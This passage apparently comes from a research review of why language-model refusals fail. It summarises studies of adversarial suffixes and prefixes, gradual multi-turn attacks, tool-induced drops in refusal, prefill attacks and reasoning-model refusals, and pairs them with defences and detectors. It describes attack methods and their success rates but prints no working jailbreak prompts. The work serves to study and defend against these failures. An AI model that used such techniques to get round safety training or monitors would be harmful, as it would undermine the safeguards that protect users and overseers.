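where Y is a layer's total attention output at the last template token and Y(T) is the part that comes from T. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. If Y is (10, 0), the suffix supplies (9, 3) and the request supplies (1, −3), the suffix scores 0.9 and the request 0.1.

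GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of added text, which included random characters, formatting instructions and hand-written demands to comply. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after about layer 7 and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Suffixes with higher scores at layer 20 also tended to work on more requests (rank correlation 0.55). The same trend appeared among prompts that the model still refused, so a suffix can dominate the attention output without causing a flip.

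*Attention Slipping* (2025) found a similar shift in four other models. In Gemma 2 9B, the median share of attention on the request fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so the fall was not just the result of having more text to attend to.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to counter the effect. They took the highest-attention 1% of connections from the user's text to the template tokens and reduced their strength by 90%.

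| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. However, the attacks used existing suffixes, and a new search against the modified models might find others that work. This method also has no guarantee, unlike certified defences, which hold for any added text up to a fixed length.

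### Text placed before the request

A prefix can stop a model from refusing without drawing attention away from the request in most layers. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran the same kind of search for prefixes and suffixes, using 100 harmful requests and five models. Neither position was consistently more effective.

| Model | Success with text first | Success with text last |
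|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |

They also tried each text in the position it wasn't designed for. Counting a success in either position raised the success rate for Vicuna's prefixes from 83% to 99%, though part of the gain may come from the second attempt. The other gains were between 0 and 9 points. A test that tries only one position can therefore miss some failures.

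In Llama 2 7B, successful suffixes drew more attention than the request in the later layers, in line with Ben-Tov and colleagues' results. With successful prefixes, most layers attended more to the request, and only some earlier layers attended more to the prefix. The other models showed the same trend.

Attention to the request therefore doesn't prove that the model represents it as harmful. A prefix can alter the activations at the request's tokens, so later tokens may attend to the request and still receive a changed signal. This would explain the results, but Eddoubi and colleagues measured only attention and suggest examining refusal directions as well. They measured attention from the opening words of the reply, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the attention output at the last template token, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

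### Whether harm or refusal features fall

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to separate recognition of harm from refusal. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B that affected refusals in seven categories of harm. They treated features common to all seven categories as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features by about half in both models, which suggests that recognition of harm feeds into refusal.

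They then took plain harmful requests that the models refused and compared them with versions disguised as harmless requests. The table shows how much the features fell in the disguised versions.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, model complied | 73% | 40% |
| Harm features, model complied | 49% | 10% |
| Refusal features, model refused | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, model refused | 30% | 5% |

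When Llama 3.1 8B complied, its harm features were almost unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B they fell by half, so that model may have failed to refuse partly because it didn't detect the harm.

Yeo and colleagues also left some requests unchanged and added phrases that presented them as fiction or satire. The refusal features fell by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama, close to the figures for the disguised requests, which were reworded. The main results don't include matching figures for the harm features, so the contrast between the harm and refusal features is based on the reworded requests.

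Yeo and colleagues also tracked the refusal features as they added a phrase one token at a time. In an example from Gemma, most of the drop in these features came at a single word that marked the request as fiction. After that word, suppressing the harm features had much less additional effect, perhaps because the refusal features had already lost most of their strength.

They chose readable phrases because they found GCG suffixes ineffective on both models. Ben-Tov and colleagues used GCG successfully on the same two models, but in one of their tests the average suffix worked on only 11% of requests in Gemma and 2% in Llama, so a small trial could easily have found no suffix that worked.

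### Where the accounts conflict

In the studies that measured the refusal signal just before the reply, the signal weakened when added text got the model to comply. The studies differ on how much of the harm signal remained at that point. Yin and colleagues report substantial activity in the middle layers, while Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the request's contribution almost disappeared. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since Yin and colleagues sorted heads only in Llama models and Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma. Yeo and colleagues also found that harm features survived better in Llama.

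Both findings could also be true of the same model. Safety-aligned heads respond strongly to the added suffix. Yin and colleagues count that response as a surviving harm signal, but it would count toward the suffix in the dominance score.

The studies also found these effects in different layers. The heads that Yin and colleagues identified as compromised are mostly in the first four layers, whereas dominance best predicted a suffix's success in layers 18 to 21 of Gemma-2-2B. Early suppression might lead to the later capture of attention, or the two might be separate. Researchers could test this by restoring the early heads' normal activations during a successful attack, then measuring dominance in the later layers.

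## Requests reached over several turns or with tools present

A user can start a conversation with a harmless question and ask for a little more in each message, building on the model's earlier replies, until the model gives harmful help that it would have refused if asked directly. This differs from adding text around a request, which changes the context of a request that is harmful from the outset.

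Such a conversation is an edit path in which every edit adds a turn. The path starts at h = 0 rather than h = 1, so there is nothing to refuse at first. The model fails if it keeps answering once the request has become harmful, which is an invariance error in Tramèr and colleagues' terms.

### A harmful reply that looks harmless inside the model

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied the best-known attack of this kind, Crescendo. They used Llama 3 8B and a version of it with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. The training penalty is

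max(0, cos(a, a′))

where a is the original model's activation on a piece of harmful text and a′ is the retrained model's. The penalty reaches zero when the two are at right angles. A second penalty keeps the activations on harmless text as they were.

Automated conversations of up to ten turns succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the original model and 54.2% against the defended one. In earlier tests by the defence's developers, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded against the defended model only 3.8% of the time. The conversation averages are approximate because the automated judge's ratings of success did not always match the researchers'. Success rates also varied widely among the ten harmful goals, from 7.1% to 94.4% against the defended model.

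To see what happened inside the models, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful conversations by hand. They kept the final harmful reply unchanged and varied k, the number of most recent exchanges in the input. At k = 1 the input contained only the last message and the reply, and at k = 2 it also included the previous exchange. The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges, and used it to classify the activation at each token of the reply as typical of harmful or harmless text.

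In both models, the share of tokens that the probe classified as harmful tended to fall as k rose, usually with a sharp drop from k = 1 to k = 2. With the full conversation included, the reply's activations were closer to those of harmless text. When the researchers replaced the history with the direct request but kept the same reply, the harmful share rose again.

This could explain why the defence did not transfer. Its training changed the activations for harmful single exchanges and preserved those for harmless ones. After a gradual conversation, the harmful reply produces activations closer to those for harmless exchanges, so the defence does not change them.

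Dividing the conversation into turns mattered little. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole history into a single user message, the probe's results were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. Preventing the final reply from attending to the model's earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations but barely changed it in others, where the user's messages probably had more influence.

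### Whether the shift causes the failure

Bullwinkel and colleagues showed that changing the conversation history changes the model's activations. They did not change the activations to see whether the model would then refuse, so the shift towards harmless text could accompany the failure to refuse without causing it. They also measured the shift on a reply the model had already written, whereas Arditi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal just before the reply starts.

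The probe may be unreliable on long conversations. It was trained on single exchanges, so any long history makes the input unfamiliar, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may respond to something other than harmfulness. Placing an unrelated harmless conversation before the same reply would test this. The probe's accuracy of over 99% on single exchanges is limited evidence that it is reliable, because the researchers seem to have split their data by token, so tokens from one reply could appear in both the training and the test data.

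There is better evidence that the conversation history affects what the model does. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that shortening the history, or inserting a refusal into it, made the model less likely to comply later. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared gradual conversations with ones that repeated the harmful request for a similar number of turns. In four models, repetition raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points over asking once, while the gradual approach raised it by 39 to 62 points.

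That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of gradual escalation, because repeating a request fills the conversation with refusals, and earlier refusals make a model less likely to comply. A second experiment by Li and colleagues avoids much of this problem by using preliminary questions that stayed mild. The mild questions worked as well as an escalating series in two of seven models and less well in the other five. The order of the turns therefore seems to matter as well as their number, at least in some models.

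Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* that, on average, about half of the user's messages were enough to reproduce a successful outcome. They tried several shortened versions of each conversation and recorded the shortest that worked, so chance successes may make the necessary history look shorter than it is.

### Looking for an attack in the shape of a conversation

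If no single message looks harmful, the sequence might still give the attack away. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tested this on 7,525 automated Crescendo conversations with four models, of which 69.6% succeeded. They turned each message into a vector v with a separate encoder, so that a conversation became a path through space, and calculated features of the path such as

L = Σ ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖, D = ‖v_N − v₁‖, η = D / L

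where L is the path's length, D is the distance from its first to its last point and η is its directness. A path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) has L = 7, D = 5 and η ≈ 0.71. A conversation that heads steadily towards one subject would have a high η, and one that wanders would have a low one.

Simple classifiers using these features predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.991, meaning that they scored a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen failed one 99.1% of the time. They did this mostly by counting turns, since failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average.

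Ozmen and Majumdar then used only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. In their best set-up, 32% of the conversations the classifier flagged were successful attacks (precision), and it flagged 68% of all successful attacks (recall). Of every 1,000 conversations, about 219 were successful attacks. The classifier would flag about 149 of these and miss the other 70. It would also flag about 313 conversations that were not successful attacks.

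This correction also removed most of the attacks that an operator would want to catch. The remaining 2,926 conversations include about 640 successes, or 12% of the original total, because the other successful attacks ended before the sixth turn. The results therefore provide little evidence about quick attacks.

The AUROC was still 0.61 with only the first two turns, so some of the signal appeared early. Llama Guard 4, an external classifier, scored 0.58 on all six turns and 0.49 on the first four. The comparison is unfair to Llama Guard because every conversation in the data was an attack, and flagging a failed attack counts as an error here even though a safety classifier should flag it.

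The experiment's main weakness is that it includes no ordinary conversations. It can show that successful attacks differ from failed ones, but not that either differs from conversations in which someone asks a series of related questions for a good reason.

### False alarms on ordinary conversations

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, included ordinary users. They tested a detector that calculates how a model's weights would have to change for it to begin its reply by agreeing. Harmful prompts tend to require similar changes, so the detector scores a new prompt by the cosine similarity between its change and the average change for known harmful prompts.

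With Llama 3.1 8B and 537 attack conversations written by people, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic. The AUROC fell to 0.76 when 2,000 real conversations replaced the synthetic ones. The threshold chosen on the synthetic data flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations but 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained attack templates, but an operator would face those too.

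This detector performed worse with more conversation history. Scoring each user message separately gave an AUROC of 0.81, and scoring all of them together gave 0.74. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the AUROC fell from 0.50 with separate messages to 0.32 with the full history, which means the detector tended to rate the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. In Qwen2.5 7B, the full history worked slightly better than single messages on the human-written attacks, but neither AUROC reached 0.6.

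By contrast, *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that a different detector improved when it read the accumulated user messages. False alarms fell from 51.2% to 22.0% of harmless conversations, and misses fell from 6.3% to 4.2% of harmful ones. Whether the history helps therefore depends on how a detector uses it. Some messages are revealing only in light of earlier ones, but joining all the messages can make a single revealing turn harder to detect among harmless text.

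Even 22% is a high false-alarm rate for a service where most users are harmless. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), the rate on about 1,000 ordinary conversations ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the detector and the data used to set its threshold. The test excluded conversations with known unsafe keywords, so it probably left out many of the harmless conversations most likely to trigger an alarm.

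A model can also learn to consider the earlier conversation when deciding how to reply. The defence in *TRACE* (Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation) trains Llama 3.1 8B on whole conversations, both hostile and harmless. Before each reply, the model weighs a harmless and a hostile interpretation of the conversation so far. Across seven sets of multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate was 14.5% with this defence, 31.4% with the best alternative and 74.9% without the defence.

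### Refusal when tools are present

Many assistants can now call tools, which are functions that send an email, run code or transfer money. The software describes the available tools in the model's input, so adding a tool edits the input even when the user's request stays the same.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of showing a model tools from the effect of telling it to use them. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set, and changed only the instructions and tools. The first condition was plain conversation. The second added a system prompt describing the model as an autonomous assistant, but no tools. The third showed the model the tools but required it to answer in ordinary prose. The fourth required it to carry out the task with the tools.

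| Model | Conversation | Assistant prompt, no tools | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
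| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The assistant prompt alone had little consistent effect, but all eight models refused less often once the tools were visible. Showing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall in refusal rates. A variant of the third condition, in which the system prompt also encouraged tool use, lowered refusals further.

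The researchers used a language model to judge whether a reply was a refusal when no tools were present, but with tools they checked whether the tested model called the harmful function. A reply that gave harmful help in prose without calling the function would apparently count as a refusal, so the third column may understate the effect.

The plain conversation is also an imperfect baseline. The researchers found that the models refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks in that condition, not counting replies that cited only a lack of tools. Some refusals of harmful tasks may therefore have had little to do with harm, and could have disappeared for equally unrelated reasons when the models were given tools.

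### The same harm score with a different threshold

Rodríguez and colleagues next asked whether tools stop a model from recognising harm. They computed a harm direction from the conversational prompts and used it to separate harmful from harmless tasks in the prompts with tools, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91, depending on the model. They tested each task with a direction computed from other tasks, which avoids the flaw that led Zhang and colleagues to withdraw their probe result on encoded requests.

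They then compared each task's harm score with how often the model refused it, and defined each model's threshold as the score at which it refuses half the time. With tools, all eight models had thresholds within the range of the harmful tasks' scores, so they tended to carry out lower-scoring tasks and refuse higher-scoring ones. In conversation, five models had thresholds below that range and refused even the lowest-scoring harmful tasks more than half the time. For the lowest-scoring third of tasks, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in conversation than with tools.

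Tools also lowered the harm scores of most tasks. But they moved the activations about as far along randomly chosen directions, so the drop was probably a side effect of the different input, not a specific loss of the harm signal.

The threshold result compares conversation with tool use. The refusal rates and a separate measurement both suggest that the change begins when tools become visible. In that measurement, much of the shift along a refusal direction had occurred by then.

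Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the causal role of such a signal in five open models, including Llama 3.1 70B. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in conversation, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models. Restoring it to its conversational level eliminated 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, but less than half in most models. The models mostly replaced these calls with no call rather than a safer one. Stronger changes removed nearly all unsafe calls, but they also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the text.

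The two studies appear to disagree about what weakens partly because they use different names for the same kind of measurement. Both compute a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the last token before the reply. Rodríguez and colleagues call the result a harm direction, and Gupta and colleagues call it a refusal direction. Both sets of findings can be true, because the score can fall for every request and still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at this token reflected the coming response more than the harmfulness of the request. Measuring at the last token of the request would show more clearly whether the model still recognizes harm.

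Refusals with tools were also easier to break by further edits. Rodríguez and colleagues ran GCG for up to 40 steps on tasks that a model refused both with tools and in conversation. With tools, it broke every refusal in Llama 3.1 70B and 20% in Gemma 4 12B, but it broke none in conversation in either model. The test covered only 8 to 12 tasks per model, and the search aimed for a tool call with tools but an agreeable opening in conversation, so the two searches may not have been equally difficult.

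### Testing with one isolated prompt

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused nearly the same share of tasks when these were presented as isolated conversational prompts, at 94.1% and 93.5%. When told to use tools, Llama refused 9.6% of the same tasks and Gemma refused 78.0%. A test with isolated prompts can therefore fail to show which of two models is safer, and testers can't correct for how much it overstates safety by subtracting a fixed amount.

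A single prompt can still be informative if it contains the relevant context. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacks mostly still worked when sent as one long message, so a tester can replay a recorded conversation in a single prompt. The replay can reveal a known weakness, but it can't adapt to the model's replies as an attacker would. For tool use, Rodríguez and colleagues compared a single exchange with tasks that ran over many steps. Refusal rates differed by about 7 percentage points or less in seven models, but Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 7.5% in the single exchange and 31.6% in the longer tasks. For most of these models, including the tools affected refusal rates more than including the later steps.

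The tester also has to check both the model's text and its actions. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models harmful requests and a tool that fetches a web page. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their tool calls. Refusing after the call may still prevent harm if the tool only reads, but it would come too late if the tool sends money. Counting only calls can also miss harmful answers. Mistral 7B called the tool for 7.8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven, but gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of them, mostly without using the tool.

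## Changing the first words of the model's reply

The edits so far changed text before the reply. Someone who controls the software can also write the first words of the reply, called a prefill, and let the model continue from there.

A prefill works because the model reads its own earlier words as input. It chooses token t of the reply from the distribution

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the reply so far. Nothing in this expression records who wrote the earlier tokens. If a user supplies the first k of them, the model computes token k + 1 exactly as if it had written those k tokens itself. The request is unchanged, so h stays at 1, and a model that now helps has flipped.

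Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the first words of its reply, called a prefill, and some commercial services have offered this as a feature. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and got harmful replies from all of them. They made up to 115 attempts per request, so their highest success rates, often above 95%, apply to an attacker who keeps trying.

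### Safety training and the first few tokens

An explanation dates from 2024. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which had only been through pretraining. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured, at each token k,

D(k) = KL(p(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁))

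where p is the trained model's distribution over the next token, q is the base model's, and KL is a measure of difference that equals 0 when the two are identical. D was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

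They also ran the reverse test, giving the base models the first words of a refusal. The most effective opening reduced harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. A base model can evidently continue a refusal without safety training, so the training can succeed by making the opening more likely and changing little else. The training also gives the model few chances to learn to recover from a harmful opening. People who write example replies rarely start a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal during training never has to recover.

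Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. When a model trains on an example reply, the push on the score of the correct token is

1 − p

where p is the probability that the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If a later word has a probability of 0.95, because the model has already begun refusing, the push is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that learning concentrates on the early tokens when p approaches 1 later in the reply. In the two Llama models they measured, p rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, which would halve the push and not remove it. The theorem therefore probably explains only part of the concentration. They also found that harmful text can pull a model out of a refusal that is already many tokens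 long, so longer refusals alone would not solve the problem.

Training can suppress unsafe text further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which models saw their training examples. For tokens 20 to 100, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. The models also resisted prefills better.

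### A strong harm signal and no refusal

Qi and colleagues compared the models' output probabilities, which can't show what happens to the harm signal inside the model. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined that signal in small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B. A short, agreeable prefill reduced that model's refusals of 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Software identified refusals by their stock phrases, but Kwon also checked the replies to a sample of 50 requests. Of the 48 that were not refusals, 45 contained harmful content. Refusals fell somewhat less in larger models, from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

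The prefill, like any text placed after a request, did not change the model's harm representation of the prompt. A probe at the last token of the prompt measured the strength of that representation on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.975 for the requests that the model went on to answer and 0.055 for harmless ones. However, the probe gave unsafe prompts from XSTest only 0.49, which shows that it partly depends on the style of its training data.

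With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. It still tended to refuse the requests with higher harm scores, but the tendency was modest, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72.

Kwon also switched off each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn. None of these changes lowered the refusal rate, whereas changing the first few words of the reply did.

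A prefill also has no effect on an external classifier that reads only the prompt, so the classifier returns the same verdict as before, whether or not that verdict was correct.

### Where restoring the harm signal brings refusal back

If the harm signal is intact at the prompt, adding it to the reply might restore the refusal. Kwon left the prefill in place and added the harm direction to the activations at different positions in the reply (the prefill and the next 18 tokens).

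| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Whole reply | 41% |
| Whole reply, half strength | 0% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, double strength | 6% |
| First token only | 9% |

Changing the first half of the reply was as effective as changing the whole reply, while changing the second half did almost nothing even at double strength. Some of the effect came from disruption alone. In a related run over the whole reply, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, and random directions of the same size restored 14% on average.

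The first half includes the prefill, and when Kwon changed only the tokens that the model generated, refusals stayed at 3% or less. The intervention therefore has to include the prefill, although extending it over the next few tokens makes it much stronger. The second half is only the last 11 tokens, which left the model little room to begin a refusal. Testing longer replies would show whether intervening late can make the model refuse partway through.

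Kwon got better results with a richer signal, the difference between the model's average activations early in the reply with and without the prefill. Adding this difference to the activations during the first half of new replies raised refusals from almost zero to 74%, while a random change of the same size restored no refusals. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

Replacing the activations at the start of the reply with average activations from harmful prompts had an even larger effect, bringing back every refusal. Kwon rejected this result because average activations from harmless prompts also brought back every refusal, which meant the replacement had broken the continuation.

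### Ordinary text continuation

The prefill might keep influencing the reply because the model continues to attend to it. To test this, Kwon blocked attention from the first nine generated tokens to the prefill. As a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

| Attention blocked in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals | Replies with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
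| Early tokens to prefill | 24% | 18% |
| Early tokens to other text | 1% | 50% |
| Later tokens to prefill | 4% | 53% |

Blocking early attention to the prefill reduced harmful content by 33 percentage points but raised refusals by only 21, so some replies stopped being harmful without becoming refusals. The method also can't change the first generated token, which the model computes at the last token of the prefill.

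These numbers have two possible explanations. The prefill may suppress a safety mechanism, which recovers when the model no longer has access to the prefill. Or the model may just continue the text it has access to, as language models do, and write something else when that text no longer includes the prefill.

Kwon distinguished these explanations by repeating the experiment on the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. If the prefill worked by suppressing something that safety training had added, blocking it should make little difference in the base model. But blocking it reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7B base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control. The drop was about as large as in the safety-trained model, so the prefill's effect does not depend on safety training. The effect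 comes from the same tendency that keeps a model on topic in a harmless answer.

Safety training does affect what the model writes in place of the compliant continuation. Blocking the prefill makes that continuation less probable, and the probability it loses goes to other words. Kwon measured how much of this probability goes to words of refusal, and the trained model scored 0.24 while the base model scored 0.03.

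A model that can't attend to the start of its sentence may become incoherent on any subject, and Kwon notes that the base model's text deteriorated. That would support the text-continuation explanation, but it would also make the fall in harmful content weak evidence about harm in particular. Kwon could have checked whether answers to harmless requests became incoherent too, but counted only refusals on those requests. In the safety-trained 7B model, the attention test did not clearly restore refusals, although harmful content still fell.

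### Returning to the start of a reply

If safety training acts mainly at the start of a reply, creating a new start partway through might bring the refusal back. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), software copies the unfinished reply at regular intervals, adds to the copy the template tokens that normally introduce the model's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses, the software stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

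A second version, which generates no extra text, applies a linear probe to the activations at the inserted tokens and stops the reply if the probe detects harm.

To test both, Zhang and colleagues took long harmful answers from a model they had deliberately misaligned and used the first part of each as a prefill. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B with 500 tokens of harmful text already in the reply. It also gives false alarms on XSTest's safe prompts and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

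| Method | Harmful replies refused or flagged | False alarms, XSTest | False alarms, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.4% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| New start, model's own refusal | 90.8% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| New start, probe | 100.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |

The first method restored most refusals with no further training. It also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. Without it, the model refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. With the inserted tokens, it refused more than 95% of the time even after a 500-token prefill. These results fit the account of shallow safety training, because the inserted tokens return the model to the point where that training has the most effect.

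The probe is weaker evidence about the model's own judgement. Zhang and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of labelled conversations, and it was nearly perfect even on a DeepSeek model that seldom refused when its reply began with different words. A model's activations can therefore contain the information the probe needs without the model using it to refuse.

Harm is also easier to recognise after 500 tokens of a harmful answer than from the request alone. The two external classifiers read the same text and did nearly as well as the probe, or better than the model's own refusals. Their false-alarm figures are not directly comparable with those in the first row. The unmodified model already refused 14.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, so the lower figures for the new starts apparently count only the false alarms each method added.

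Both methods require control of the software, so someone running an open-weight model can leave the checks out. If users see the reply as it is generated, they may read some harmful text before a check stops it.

### Models that reason before they reply

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so their first words belong to the reasoning rather than the reply. A refusal could form before, during or after the reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four open models. For each prompt they generated five reasoning texts, then five replies from each text.

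In all four models, replies based on different reasoning texts agreed less often than replies based on the same one. The two rates would have been equal if the models had decided before reasoning, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested when the outcome was settled in two of the models. They kept the first sentence of a reasoning text, then the first two, and so on, and had the model complete the rest ten times from each point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence, while in gpt-oss-20b it was settled gradually.

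The exact wording of that sentence mattered in the distilled model. For one request about identity theft, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores (where 1 is full compliance) of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 replies each. In a second model distilled from the same source, the same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13. The two models probably learned the same associations from their shared training text.

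The difference from gpt-oss-20b may come from training. OpenAI taught that model to reason about safety policies, while no safety training is documented for the distilled models themselves. But the models also differ in other ways. In addition, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts per model for which the reasoning clearly determined the outcome. For prompts that a model always refuses, the decision may come earlier.

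Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, narrowed the search to a single token. They compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using the score

Sₜ = (1/L) Σ hₗ,ₜ · vₗ

where L is the number of layers, hₗ,ₜ is the activation at layer l and token t, and vₗ is that layer's refusal direction. On harmful prompts, the two kinds of model had fairly similar scores until the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, the reasoning models' scores dropped sharply while the chat models' stayed high.

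Replacing the first token of the reply with a safety-related word reduced unsafe replies from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the distilled Qwen 7B model. Adding the refusal direction at the same point had a similar effect. Changes at the first token therefore affect the rest of the reply.

It is less clear that the drop in the score causes the unsafe replies. These models nearly always begin with an agreeable word, even when they go on to refuse, and the drop may just reflect that word. Kwon found this problem in a similar measurement. The harm score at the start of the reply was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with the agreeable prefill, but a phrase introducing a fun fact lowered it further, to −0.82. Also, on Yang and colleagues' measure, the drop was 189% in the Llama model and only 20% in the Qwen model, even though the Qwen model gave more unsafe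 replies.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained a special token to replace the safety-related word. This reduced unsafe replies to 2.2% and 4.8%, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the Qwen model. The token also gave only partial protection against prompts designed to get past safeguards. The success rate of GCG in the Llama model fell from 62.0% to 25.3%.

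In an earlier study, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) located the failure at the end of the reasoning. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to each token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including the same two distilled ones, the probe's score rose during the reasoning, levelled off and then fell abruptly at the last few tokens before the reply. In better-aligned models, it fell little or not at all.

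The two findings can both be true, since a score may start low, recover during the reasoning and fall again at the end. But Yin and colleagues took their examples of refusal from harmful prompts and their examples of ordinary replies from harmless ones, so the high score in the middle may mean that the probe is detecting harm, which is a separate signal from an intention to refuse. A distilled model could then recognise the harm throughout its reasoning while tending towards an answer from the first sentence, as Yamaguchi and colleagues' results suggest.

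### Openings that change a base model's refusals

The first words of a reply matter even in a model with no safety training of its own. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, mainly studied mathematics. They found that fixing the first two tokens of the reply raised the base model Olmo-3-7B's score on a maths test from 42% to 78%. They then tried this and other openings on XSTest, with eight replies per prompt. Two of the openings, labelled forms A and B in the table, contain the same everyday word and differ only in the whitespace and punctuation before it.

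| Opening | Unsafe requests refused | Harmful replies to unsafe requests | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 27.3% | 5.5% |
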